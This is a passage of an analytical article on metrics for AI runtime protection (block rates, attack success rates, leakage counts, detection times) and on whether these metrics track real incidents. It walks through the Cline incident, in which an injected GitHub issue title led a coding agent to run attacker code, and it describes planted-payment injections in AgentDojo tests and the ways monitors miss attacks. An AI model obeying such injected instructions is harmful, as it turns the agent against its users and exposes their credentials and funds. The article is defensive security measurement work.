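# Measuring AI runtime protection: security metrics and the evidence that they track fewer incidents

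## What runtime protection does and what can be measured

Runtime protection is the set of controls that inspect, restrict or block an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions while it is in use. Safety training, by contrast, changes the model before release. Some runtime controls are guardrails, which are filters or classifiers that check an input, an output or a planned action and may block it. Others are rules about which files a system may open or which programs it may run. Runtime controls matter most for AI agents, in which a large language model also calls tools, for instance to search a mailbox or run a command.

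The best-known attack on such systems is prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not intend. In the indirect form, the attacker puts the instructions in a web page, an email or a bug report for an agent to read, rather than sending them to the model directly. The model receives its real instructions and the content it reads as one stream of text, so it has to distinguish between them and sometimes fails.

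Vendors and researchers describe runtime protection using block rates, attack success rates, leakage counts and detection times. Buyers want fewer and smaller incidents, and it is unclear whether better results on these metrics lead to that. In August 2026 OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, put prompt injection first on its list for language-model applications. Incident counts alone would have left it out of the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP's explanation is that "teams fight injection hard", so few clean attacks reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would be just as low if attacks were rare or victims failed to notice them, and the count alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

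### One attack, from bug report to loss

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool. In December 2025 its maintainers set up an agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude, to sort incoming bug reports on the code-hosting site GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run shell commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) acknowledges that an attacker could therefore write a report title that tricked Claude into running the attacker's code. The agent had few rights over the project itself, but it shared a store of reusable files with the nightly job that publishes new versions, and an attacker could use that store to reach the publishing credentials.

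The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw, reported it privately on January 1, 2026, and got no substantive answer for more than five weeks. He then published it in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes, but while replacing its credentials it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. On February 17 someone used that token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool, which installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, on the machine of anyone who updated. The release stayed up for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays a figure of roughly 4,000 downloads. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Cline reports that nobody accessed user data.

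Khan called the bug-report agent the most obvious way in but wasn't certain. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) later traced the entry to a single GitHub report with an injected title.

### Where the controls act

The title went straight into Claude's prompt. An input filter would have checked the text before it reached the model. Indirect injections often arrive in the result of a tool call, so a filter that checks only what the user typed misses them. For this reason, Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open standard for placing checks inside agents, lists eight points: at start-up, on the user's input, before and after each call to the model, before and after each tool call, on the final output, and at shutdown. At each point, a policy can allow the step, warn, deny it or escalate it. The usual measure for an input filter is its block rate, the share of known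 attacks it stops.

*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) estimates the chance that an agent obeys an injection once the injected text is in its context. The method marks the first step at which the text is present, replays the recorded episode exactly up to that step, and then lets the agent continue several times independently. The estimate is the share of these runs in which the agent obeys the injection.

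That last condition is easy to overlook. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), Anthropic's small model Haiku went through four data-deletion trials with the injection placed in the first tool's output. Haiku called no tools in these trials, so it never received the injection. A success rate alone would still count all four as safe, though they are not evidence that the model resists. A different trial does provide that evidence, because Haiku called the tool, received an instruction to change someone's permissions, and finished its audit without obeying.

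If the model complies and proposes an action, an action monitor can judge the action before it runs. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that passes, holds or blocks each proposed step based on the steps before it. In the paper's example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link. Each step looks routine, but together they expose confidential data. In live tests, the monitor reached a safety rate of 72.92% while the agent kept 90.38% of its usefulness on ordinary tasks. The monitor added an average of 25 milliseconds per call. This delay is separate from detection latency, which is the time from the start of an attack to the alert.

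Permission checks are cruder and don't depend on recognising an attack. Khan's first recommendation to Cline was to take the shell and the file-editing tools away from the bug-report agent. Without them, a fooled model could still have written a silly reply to a bug report, but it would have had no shell to run the attacker's code in. Some systems instead require a human to approve each action, which seems to work less well than it sounds. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites Anthropic data in which users approved 93% of such requests.

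A permission check can also run below the agent, in the operating system's core. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that compares what the agent's processes do with what the user asked for. In tests with 126 attack runs and 43 harmless ones, it stopped between 61.1% and 100% of attacks, depending on the model, and the agents retained at least 96.8% of their usefulness.

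Output filters run last. They check the final answer for secrets or personal data, and their detections count toward the leakage count, the number of actual or attempted leaks of protected data found. In the Cline case, an output filter on the agent would have found nothing. The credentials were in a different job and were reachable through the shared file store, so the agent's replies never had to contain them.

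Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) give numbers for most of this sequence in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*. They relabelled about 460,000 attempts from LLMail-Inject, a public Microsoft challenge in which participants tried to hijack an AI email assistant. The last column shows each stage's number divided by the previous stage's.

| Stage reached | Share of all attack emails | Share of those that reached the previous stage |
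|---|---|---|
| The assistant retrieved the email | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| The email got past the defence | 48.5% | 49% |
| The assistant called a tool | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| The call had the right destination and content | 0.72% | 42% |

An analyst could correctly report either that the defence caught about half of the attacks or that fewer than 1% of the same attacks succeeded. Most of the difference comes from the assistant itself, which took no action on about 96% of the emails that got past the defence. The 0.72% success rate still amounts to more than 3,300 successful attacks out of 460,000, in a contest where a failed attempt had little consequence for the attacker.

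### Four results of any detector

A detector, whether it checks text or monitors actions, has four possible outcomes: it flags an attack (a true alarm), lets an attack through (a miss), flags something harmless (a false alarm), or lets something harmless through (a correct pass).

Suppose a filter receives 10,000 messages, 10 of which are attacks, and blocks 9 of the attacks and 1% of the harmless messages. That makes 9 true alarms, 1 miss, about 100 false alarms and about 9,890 correct passes. The block rate, the share of attacks blocked, is 9 out of 10. The false alarm rate, the share of harmless messages blocked, is 1%. The blocked share of traffic is about 1.1%, and more than nine in ten of the blocked messages are harmless.

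In a test, the testers know where the 10 attacks are because they planted them, but in live use the operator sees only 109 flagged messages and 9,891 unflagged ones, with the missed attack somewhere among the unflagged. Calculating a block rate requires the number of missed attacks, so it can't be done from live traffic alone. Dashboards that show "attacks blocked" count true and false alarms together unless someone has reviewed them by hand.

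False alarm rates also depend heavily on which harmless text the tester chooses. Hashmi and colleagues trained a detector on two sets of attack data, and it flagged 65.2% of harmless texts containing suspicious-looking words such as "ignore". After they added similar harmless texts to the training data, it flagged only 0.6%. The retrained detector did slightly worse on one attack benchmark, where its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, fell from 0.770 to 0.730.

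### Expected harm as a product

Risk analysts outside AI have long split risk into how often a loss happens and how large it is. The Open Group's *Open FAIR Risk Analysis Process Guide*, a manual for a widely taught method in conventional security, asks for the "probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". Van Haren's *The Open FAIR Body of Knowledge* splits the frequency again, into how often a threat acts and how vulnerable the target is. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, carry the idea over to AI. They multiply the frequency of triggering events by the probability that the whole sequence follows and by the resulting harm. Their worked domain is attackers who use AI, whereas runtime protection mostly concerns attacks on AI, but the arithmetic carries over:

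**expected harm = N × c × a × L**

Here N is the number of attacks per year whose text gets past any input filter and into the model's context. The chance that the model then complies is c, and the chance that a harmful action is possible once it has complied is a. The action is possible if the tool exists, the permissions allow it, and no monitor stops it. L is the average loss when the action goes through.

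In an invented example, attackers send 1,000 injections a year and the filter blocks 90%, so N is 100. The model complies with 1 in 20 of those that get through. A harmful action is possible in a fifth of those cases (a = 0.2), and each one costs $50,000. Expected harm is 100 × 0.05 × 0.2 × $50,000, or $50,000 a year. Raising the block rate to 95% halves it. Keeping the filter at 90% and removing enough permissions to lower a to 0.02 cuts it to $5,000. If the block rate rises to 95% but attackers send four times as many injections, expected harm doubles from the original $50,000 to $100,000, even though the filter's score improved.

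The familiar measures each cover a piece of this product.

| Measure | Factor it bears on | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Block rate of an input filter | N, in part | How many attacks people send; everything after the filter |
| Attack success rate | c, and also a if the test runs real tools | How often attacks come; what they cost |
| Tools and data within the agent's reach | a | How often anyone fools the model |
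| Leakage count | Data leaving or trying to leave, after c and partly after a | What the data was worth; routes nobody watches |
| Detection latency | L | How often there is anything to detect |
| False alarm rate | None; it is a cost of protection | All four factors |

Multiplying figures from separate tests can mislead, because each probability in the formula is conditional on the previous step. A filter lets through a biased sample of attacks, probably those that look least like attacks, and the model may be more or less likely to obey these than the rest. The order of steps can also vary, as *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) treats the stages of an attack as optional and able to occur out of sequence. Finally, an average hides the spread of losses. The Open Group's guide points out that whoever bears the risk faces the whole distribution, including rare years of ruinous losses.

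### Proxies and outcomes

An outcome measure records the harm itself, such as incidents, insurance claims or money lost. A proxy measure is used in its place because it is easier to obtain. Proxies include block rates, attack success rates and the benchmark scores that Murray and colleagues want to map onto risk estimates. *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, includes both kinds. It lists incidents per year and cost per incident among the metrics that help an organisation make strategic decisions, alongside measures of whether controls are in place and working. It also advises against adopting numbers just because they are available, and says that figures are usually better left out unless they directly show how a valid control performs or track a material risk.

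Outcomes are closer to what people care about, but they are noisy. Cline rated the impact on its users as low, but the attacker had a working publishing token and could have put a password stealer in the same 4,000 or so downloads over the same eight hours. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, has an entry for the case, and a count of entries would be no higher if the payload had been malicious. The measured duration also depends on the starting point. Cline's eight hours run from the bad release, but Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly publishing job from January 31 onward, more than two weeks earlier.

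Specialists disagree about which numbers to trust. Security teams that run these systems tend to favour operational counts of blocks, leaks and response times, because these come from real traffic and arrive soon enough to act on. Researchers who test systems by attacking them argue that only planted attacks reveal what the protection misses, so attack success rates should be reported alongside false alarm rates. Those who think like insurers hold that only incidents and losses show whether protection was worth its price. Those who favour containment, a view OWASP (2026) endorses, assume that someone will eventually fool the model, so they measure what the model could then reach.

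## The case for operational counts: blocks, leaks and response times

A security operations team must regularly decide which alert to open first, whether last night's update broke a filter, and how many analysts to request in the next budget. Incident records help little with these decisions because large incidents are rare. Benninghoff notes in *Measuring Incident Duration* (2025), citing breach research by the Cyentia Institute, that large public security incidents reach a given organisation only about once every three to ten years, which would give a team between one and three data points a decade. An AI gateway, the checkpoint through which a company routes its requests to AI models, produces data every minute.

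The data also comes from the company's own users, documents and attackers, whereas a test set is someone's guess at them. Some uses of the data don't require knowing which requests were attacks. If a filter flags about 360 requests on a normal day and none on Tuesday, either the filter or the log has failed, or traffic is bypassing both. Atlassian's *Incident management for high-velocity teams* likewise recommends watching for uncharacteristic rises and falls in alerts, then investigating the cause.

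For staffing, the raw count is better than a proxy. Suppose analysts review every flagged request at two minutes each, and the filter flags 10,890 a month. That is 363 hours of work, or a little over two full-time people, whether the flags are right or wrong. Budgets work in a similar way at a larger scale: O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* describes how engineers at Microsoft's cloud service Azure used incident data to decide where to invest as the service grew. ("SRE" is site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running.)

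In *12 KPIs to Prove Your AI Agent Security Program Works in 2026*, a blog post for the agent-security vendor Akto, Rushali suggests dropping an indicator from the dashboard if the team would do nothing when it moved ten points. This is a good test, and many operational counts pass it, but a yearly count of major incidents mostly fails because it hardly ever changes.

### Seven measures and their formulas

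Akto's list has twelve indicators, including the share of agents a company has discovered, the share of violations its guardrails blocked, and average detection and remediation times. CrowdStrike's *Measuring AI-Enabled Success* (2026) adds automatic blocks, redactions of sensitive data, and the ratio of prevented threats to actual incidents. Both companies sell products that produce such numbers, so their lists are good evidence of what buyers will see on a dashboard, but they don't provide evidence that the numbers track harm.

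The table gives the measures that matter most for runtime protection.

| Measure | Formula | Data source |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked share of traffic | Blocked requests ÷ all requests | Gateway or guardrail log |
| Leakage count | Detections of protected data leaving, or trying to leave, per month | Output-filter log, user reports |
| Policy-violation rate | Attempted actions that break a rule ÷ all monitored actions | Log of tool calls, read against the written policy |
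| Coverage | Monitored AI use ÷ all AI use | Inventory of agents, checked against network, login and expense records |
| Mean time to detect | Sum of (detection time − start time) ÷ number of detected incidents | Alert timestamps, plus investigators' estimate of the start |
| Mean time to respond | Sum of (containment time − detection time) ÷ number of contained incidents | Incident tickets |
| Added delay per request | Response time with the control − response time without it | Gateway timestamps, or the same requests run both ways |

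Coverage is harder to calculate than it looks because the denominator includes agents nobody has found, so it is always an estimate. Rushali calculates it by multiplying two shares, which are discovered agents as a share of the estimated total and the share of discovered agents whose prompts and tool calls somebody monitors. A company that has found 70% of its agents and monitors 80% of those has a coverage of 56%. Coverage by agents can also differ from coverage by requests, because it counts a rarely used agent the same as a busy one.

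The policy-violation rate is more useful when broken down by type, because the total hides which problem to fix. Rushali separates access to forbidden data, calls to unauthorised tools, and attempts at restricted operations. A rise in unauthorised tool calls suggests that permissions are badly set, while a rise in data violations suggests that an agent can access too much data.

"MTTR" is notoriously ambiguous because the R can stand for repair, recovery, resolution, remediation or response. IBM's *What is mean time to repair (MTTR)?* divides total repair time by the number of repairs. Rootly's *Incident response metrics* advises teams to pick one meaning and define the start and stop times before measuring. Cline's response time was 30 minutes measured from when Adnan Khan published the flaw, but more than five weeks measured from his private report. Neither figure is a time to containment,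 since the exposed token stayed active.

Added delay is the simplest of the seven, but its average can also mislead. Nobody would notice DreamGuard's 25 milliseconds per call in a chat, but an agent that makes 40 calls in a row takes an extra second. If a few calls take much longer, users will notice them, so reports should include a high percentile as well as the average.

### What NIST asks of a measure

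NIST recommends documenting each measure in a standard form that lists its formula, target, data source, timing and the people responsible for it. It also recommends that, where possible, different people collect and own the data, to avoid a conflict of interest. A vendor's dashboard raises this concern because the company that sells the filter also defines and counts its successes. The figures may still be accurate, but a buyer would want the raw log to check them.

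NIST wants measures that come out the same whoever takes them, that others can repeat under identical conditions, and that refer to a fixed point in time. The share of traffic blocked meets these criteria very well, because two people with the same log will get the same answer. Mean time to detect meets them less well, because someone has to judge when the attack began.

Repeatable numbers can still be irrelevant. NIST gives the example of a company whose main goal is to keep its public website available, but which measures the average number of port scans (probes for open network connections) per day. The figure may be accurate, but it will have little to do with the goal.

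The agency also sorts measures into four types. Implementation measures, which include coverage, record whether controls are in place. Efficiency measures, which include the two mean times, concern timeliness. Impact measures concern costs, fines and other effects on the organisation. Effectiveness measures are meant to establish whether a control achieves the desired outcome, and vendors would like their block counts to be classed as this type. Rushali calls a statement such as "94 percent of violating actions were blocked" an outcome. It is a proxy by the definitions used here, and whether it even measures effectiveness depends on who counted the violations that got through.

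### Two months at one gateway

A hypothetical gateway handles 1,000,000 requests a month and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It stops 900 of the 1,000 attacks it receives in the first month and 1,800 of the 3,000 it receives in the second.

| | Month one | Month two |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Attacks stopped | 900 | 1,800 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,990 | 9,970 |
| **Total blocks** | **10,890** | **11,770** |
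| Blocked share of traffic | 1.09% | 1.18% |
| **Attacks missed** | **100** | **1,200** |
| Block rate | 90% | 60% |

Twelve times as many attacks reached the model, so expected harm is also twelve times as high if the model's compliance, its permissions and the average loss stay the same. An operator who sees only total blocks sees an 8% rise, which looks like a slightly busy month. If analysts review the blocked requests and remove the false alarms, the count becomes more misleading, because confirmed attacks stopped have doubled and someone will probably report that as a success.

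Attackers sent three times as many attacks while the filter caught a smaller share of them, perhaps because the attackers had found a new phrasing. More attacks raise the block count and a weaker filter lowers it, so the count alone can't show how much each changed. The total hardly changes because most blocks are false alarms, as tends to happen when attacks are rare.

Rushali's formula for guardrail effectiveness divides blocked violations by total violations. If the total includes missed violations, the result falls from 90% to 60%, which is what the operator needs to know. But the gateway's log doesn't list misses. A gateway that blocks everything it flags and takes its total from those flags will report 100% in both months.

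CrowdStrike's ratio of prevented threats to incidents uses outside information and can reveal when protection gets worse. Suppose that every missed attack does some damage and that investigators discover one in ten. They find 10 incidents in month one and 120 in month two, so the ratio falls from 90 to 15, correctly signaling a problem. If instead they only have time to investigate and confirm ten incidents a month, the ratio rises from 90 to 180 even though protection got much worse. The result depends on the investigators' workload, which the ratio doesn't measure.

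CrowdStrike rightly warns that a company can reach zero incidents by blocking everything, and it wants incidents read alongside employees' use of approved tools and the time it takes to put new ones into service. Those measures help guard against a filter that blocks too much, but they don't help with the second month, when the filter was letting more through.

### Leaks found and attacks never found

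A leakage count is misleading in a different way, because it goes up when detection improves. Suppose 50 leaks happen in a month and the output filter recognises 20 of them. The company then installs a filter that recognises 80% of leaks and also tightens access, so that real leaks fall to 30. The new count is 24, a rise of 20%, even though real leaks have fallen by 40%. This gives a manager who has promised the board fewer leaks an incentive to bring back the old filter.

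Rushali likewise concedes that a rising number of prompt injection detections may only mean that detection is improving. By the same reasoning, a falling count may mean that there are fewer attacks or that the detector no longer recognises them.

A leakage count is more useful when it separates data the filter stopped from data that got out. The count of stopped data mostly reflects how active the filter is. The count of data that got out is a closer measure of harm, though it includes only the leaks that somebody found.

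*A Survey on Security Metrics* (Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu, 2016) represents the true state of each computer in a network as 0 if it is secure and 1 if an attacker has compromised it. A second list of zeros and ones represents what the defender believes. Misses and false alarms make the defender's list differ from the true states, and every operational measure comes from the defender's list.

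Detection latency suffers from this more than most metrics, because an attack that nobody finds has no detection time, so mean time to detect leaves it out. Suppose ten attacks hit a company in one quarter. The team finds eight of them, each after two hours, and reports a mean of two hours. In the next quarter, there are ten more attacks. The team again finds eight after two hours each, but it also searches old logs and finds the other two, which had been running for 60 days. The mean rises to about 12 days even though the team did better work. If the team hadn't searched the logs, the mean would have stayed at two hours.

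Reporting how many attacks the team found within a day avoids part of this problem. In this example the number is eight in both quarters, and the team can list the two late discoveries separately. Undiscovered attacks still don't appear in either count.

### Whether a mean time can show a real improvement

Even when a team finds every incident, its average incident duration may not show that it has got faster. The Google engineer Štěpán Davidovič tested this by simulation in *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021). The incidents were software outages rather than attacks, but security teams use the same averages. Dark Reading's *Why Mean Time to Repair Is Not Always A Useful Security Metric* traces these averages to manufacturing, where the same parts fail in much the same ways.

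Davidovič took real incident durations from three companies and split each company's incidents into two groups. He shortened every incident in one group by 10%, to simulate a product that always worked, and left the other group unchanged. Then he compared the two means and repeated the exercise many times. Each group held roughly 50 to 300 incidents. The table combines the results quoted in FireHydrant's *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?* with the incident numbers from Nash's *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (2022).

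| Company | Incidents in 2019 | Runs in which the mean got worse | Runs showing a gain of at least 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 173 | 38% | 49% |
| B | 103 | 40% | 50% |
| C | 609 | 20% | 64% |

So a manager at company A who bought a product that worked every time would have had more than a one-in-three chance of seeing the mean get worse. The mean can also improve when nothing has changed.

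This happens because most incidents are short and a few are extremely long. Using company B's figures, Benninghoff built a distribution in which half of all incidents end within 70 minutes and one in twenty lasts more than nine hours. Its mean is about 153 minutes and its standard deviation is about 297, so a 10% improvement shortens the mean by about 15 minutes. With 50 incidents in each group, chance alone typically moves the difference between the two means by about 57 minutes. The improved group will therefore have the longer mean about 39% of the time, which is very close to Davidovič's result for company B.

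In *Rethinking Reliability* (Nash, 2022), Nash describes repeating the experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies, and the mean got longer about a third of the time. Having more incidents helps only somewhat. In her *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, one company with thousands of incidents came closest to a reliable answer, but its results were still sometimes wrong. Nash points out that a company can get more data for this metric only by having more incidents.

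She also found no link between how long an incident lasted and how severe it was, apart from tiny effects at two companies. This matters because people usually justify measuring detection and response times by arguing that faster teams suffer smaller losses. But I would not assume the result also holds for attacks.

An intruder with an extra day can copy more files, while a week-long outage in a minor feature may harm almost nobody.

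Some critics would drop mean response time as a metric. Surfing Complexity's *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (2025) plots 591 incidents from 2025 at Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, on a control chart. These charts, which come from manufacturing, mark values too extreme to be routine variation, and several incidents fell outside the limits. The longest incident lasted about 18 days but was minor, while the longest critical one lasted less than eight hours. The post concludes that response times are fundamentally unpredictable and that their mean will "forever be useless".

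That goes further than the chart can support. In the distribution Benninghoff built, about 1.5% of incidents lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, a common limit. About nine of the 591 incidents would therefore fall outside it even if the company's response never changed.

Benninghoff proposes still measuring durations but replacing the mean with the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the durations and converts the result back. This reduces the influence of the longest incidents. In his simulations, 100 incidents before a change and 100 after were enough to detect a halving of durations 97% of the time. Detecting a 10% improvement with similar reliability took 4,000 incidents in each group. An organisation with 100 incidents a year would need 40 years of data before the change and 40 after, though 80 such organisations could pool the same amount of data in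 one year.

This seems the better position, but it doesn't much help a single company running AI agents. With a dozen incidents a year of the kind Benninghoff modelled, a company using the ordinary mean would get the direction of a 10% improvement wrong about 45% of the time. De Vesine and Luck, engineers at the monitoring company Datadog, warn that average recovery times and raw incident counts produce spurious insights and perverse incentives when events are this infrequent. People still use the averages despite Davidovič's case against them, as a speaker on a Google podcast about reliability remarked.

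### Where the counts work

Some operators have moved towards thresholds. In *Incident Metrics*, GitLab, which hosts software projects, still sets a target of under 30 minutes for mean time to mitigation. It also aims to mitigate more than 80% of its serious incidents within 30 minutes, and to have its own staff or systems detect more than 80%. In the mitigation share, a three-day incident counts the same as a 31-minute one, so it can't dominate the result. The share is still noisy in small samples. With 20 incidents and a true rate of 80%, chance will typically move the result by about nine percentage points.

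The internal-detection target is a useful addition for security because it tracks how often outsiders notice a problem first. Khan's report to Cline would have counted against the company, even though no attack had happened yet and there was no detection time to measure.

Defenders of operational counts can accept most of the criticism above and still argue that the counts are useful. Counts help a company locate faults, such as a filter that has stopped reporting or an agent that keeps calling a tool it shouldn't have access to. They can also show a trend if the company knows how much of its AI use it monitors and how many attacks are arriving.

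Coverage is the easier of the two to deal with. If a company raises its coverage from 50% to 100% in a quarter, recorded violations will roughly double even if behaviour doesn't change, assuming the newly monitored agents resemble the old ones. To correct for this, it can report violations per monitored action or track only the agents it monitored throughout. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, suggests that boards ask what percentage of AI use the company can see. Without that figure, a low count may only mean that employees have moved to tools the company doesn't monitor.

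Attack volume takes more work to estimate, because the missed attacks are among the requests the gateway let through. People can estimate it by reading a random sample of unflagged requests. At the invented gateway, a sample of 10,000 would contain about one missed attack in month one and about twelve in month two. That difference is large enough to signal a problem, if the readers recognise the attacks. Reading the sample at two minutes per request would take 333 hours a month, almost as long as reviewing every flagged request.

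Planting known attacks takes much less work. If the operator sent 200 of them through the gateway each month, and they were as hard to catch as the real ones, the gateway would stop about 180 in month one and 120 in month two. The operator would notice the fall in the block rate within a day. But this test is only reliable if the planted attacks resemble what real attackers send.

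## The case for attack tests: success rates and false alarms

Machine-learning security researchers and AI labs tend to use planted attacks as their central measurement, whereas an operations team would use them mainly to check a dashboard. Researchers and labs favour them mainly because a tester can count the attacks that were missed, which an operator can't do from a live log alone.

A tester can also send the same attacks to the same agent with the filter on and then off, and attribute the difference in results to the filter. Live traffic rarely allows such a comparison, because two companies with different filters receive different attacks, so their logs don't show which filter is better. Testers can make the comparison before release, when there are no incidents to count, and they can include attacks that no criminal has tried yet.

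Supporters of testing don't have to believe that a test predicts the number of incidents, since that also depends on how often attacks come.

### Four rates

A complete test has attack runs and harmless runs, and gives four basic rates.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Attack runs in which the attacker's goal came about ÷ all attack runs |
| Block rate | Attacks the control stopped ÷ all attacks that reached the control |
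| False alarm rate | Harmless runs the control flagged or blocked ÷ all harmless runs |
| Task success on harmless work | Harmless tasks the agent completed ÷ all harmless tasks it attempted |

The first two need not add up to 100%, because the agent may ignore an attack that the filter let through. The last two are needed to detect a control that blocks everything, since it would have a perfect attack success rate of zero.

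### One test in AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a public benchmark that several of the 2026 papers use or extend. It has four simulated settings (banking, messaging, travel and an office workspace) and 97 ordinary user tasks, according to *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026).

In a typical banking task, the user asks the agent to send $50 to Alice. Before the run, the tester hides an instruction to pay a different account somewhere the agent will read it, such as in the description of an old transaction. The agent then reads the user's account and calls its payment tool as usual, but the money is simulated.

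Afterwards the tester checks both whether Alice got her $50 and whether the other account got anything, because one result doesn't determine the other. If the agent pays both, it has finished the user's task but also given the attacker what they wanted. It may instead notice the planted text and stop work, which defeats the attack but leaves Alice unpaid.

The tester repeats this with other tasks and other planted instructions, then runs the tasks again with nothing planted. The tester does all of this both with and without the defence, which makes four batches of runs. If a paper leaves out the attack runs without the defence, readers can't tell how much the defence helped, because most of the attacks might have failed anyway.

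Kashyap and colleagues extended AgentDojo to test Argus, their kernel-level check, on an agent that runs real shell commands. Each planted instruction leaves a trace if the agent obeys it, such as a particular file or network connection, and a script looks for the trace after the run without using Argus's own alerts. They complain that other benchmarks typically score attacks by the defence's own signal, which is circular because a defence that misses an attack would also fail to record the miss.

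### Who gets the credit when an attack fails

In the Argus tests, an attack counts as successful if its effect occurred, even when Argus raised an alert. This strict rule seems right, because an alert can't undo a data leak. The rule for failed attacks is more generous to the defence. The paper calculates the defence success rate as 100% minus the attack success rate, which includes attacks that the model declined on its own.

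To remove that credit, the last column of this table shows the fall in the attack success rate as a share of the rate without Argus.

| Agent's model | Attack success without Argus | Attack success with Argus | Defence success rate | Successful attacks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 61.1% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 72.1% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100% |
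| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 63.1% | 35% |

Argus appears to do slightly better with GLM-5.2 than with GPT-5.1 when judged by defence success rate, but much worse when judged by the last column. Its perfect score with Opus 4.7 is mostly due to the model itself.

The two rates may also have slightly different denominators. The benchmark has 126 attack scenarios, and 38.9% matches 49 out of 126, but no whole number out of 126 gives 97.3%. That rate matches 108 out of 111, a denominator that doesn't fit 38.9%. If the rates do come from different sets, the improvement for GPT-5.1 is only approximate, though an effect that large would be unlikely to disappear.

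Each scenario ran five times and counted as a win for the attacker if any run succeeded. This rule would raise the success rate of an attack with an independent 20% chance in each run to 67%.

Rassul and Rashid's AgentShield needs a different kind of score because its main purpose is to detect hijacked agents. It plants decoy tools and fake credentials, and keeps a list of approved values such as known account numbers. It raises an alarm if the agent touches a decoy or uses an unapproved value. The detection rate counts alarms whether or not the attack later succeeded.

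Over 512 attack runs per model, AgentShield raised alarms in 25.8% to 36.5% of runs. The models ignored most of the attacks, which left little to detect. Of the attacks that the agent obeyed, AgentShield caught 117 of 129 on GPT-4o-mini (90.7%) and all 125 on GPT-5-mini. In a later comparison in the same paper, also with 512 runs per model, no attacks on GPT-5-mini succeeded, so the 125 must come from different attacks or a looser definition of success. If "obeying" includes merely touching a decoy, some of the 125 count as caught by definition.

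*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) reports that its defence blocked 94.3% of the injections that would have worked without it. The rate therefore does not credit the defence for attacks the model would have refused anyway. But the defence inspects only tool calls, and the paper puts attacks that change only the agent's words out of scope. The 94.3% therefore excludes cases where a planted instruction makes the agent write a false summary or pass on a phishing link, even if the user believes it.

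*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) reports a relative reduction instead. Its guardrail system for groups of agents cut the attack success rate by 71.5% to 86.3%, depending on the model. An 80% cut could mean a fall from 50% to 10% or from 1% to 0.2%, a difference that would matter to a buyer. The figure also pools six benchmarks that use their own definitions of a successful attack, including leaked private data and sabotaged performance. It fairly summarizes the overall drop in bad results but doesn't give the probability of any particular one.

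The difference between a filter failing and harm occurring is easiest to see with robots. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated household robot 300 unsafe instructions, disguised by five attack methods. These attacks are jailbreaks (attempts to make a model do what it should refuse) rather than prompt injections, because the attacker is the person giving the orders. The bypass rate is the share of episodes in which the guardrail never intervened, and the hazard success rate is the share in which the harm, such as a fire, happened in the simulator.

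Harm followed in 47.74% of episodes without a guardrail and 23.85% with a guardrail called RoboGuard, even though RoboGuard's bypass rate was 82.05%. Wang and colleagues credit its replanning, which sends a risky plan back to the robot for another try. The bypass rate doesn't seem to count all of this replanning as intervention, because stopping harm in the remaining 18% of episodes could lower the harm rate by at most about 18 points, and the rate fell by 24.

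The harm rate can also exceed the bypass rate. RoboSafe, which checks each movement just before the robot makes it, had a bypass rate of 4.01% and a harm rate of 4.35% under one attack method. Presumably, some of the harm occurred in episodes where the guardrail intervened too late.

Suppose we run one test of a defence, with 1,000 attack runs. Without the defence, the model ignores 900 attacks and obeys 100. With it, alarms go off in 300 runs, including 95 of the 100 with obeyed attacks. Ninety of those 95 alarms stop the attack and five come too late. Ten attacks therefore succeed, five with a late alarm and five with no alarm.

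| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 10 ÷ 1,000 | 1% |
| Defence success rate, as Kashyap and colleagues define it | 990 ÷ 1,000 | 99% |
| Reduction in successful attacks, as Kachuee and colleagues report it | 90 ÷ 100 | 90% |
| Alarms on all attempts, as Rassul and Rashid count them | 300 ÷ 1,000 | 30% |
| Alarms on obeyed attacks, also from Rassul and Rashid | 95 ÷ 100 | 95% |
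| Bypass rate, as Wang and colleagues define it | 700 ÷ 1,000 | 70% |

All six results are correct. The vendor will probably advertise 99% and a competitor could truthfully mention the 70%.

### The cost in harmless work

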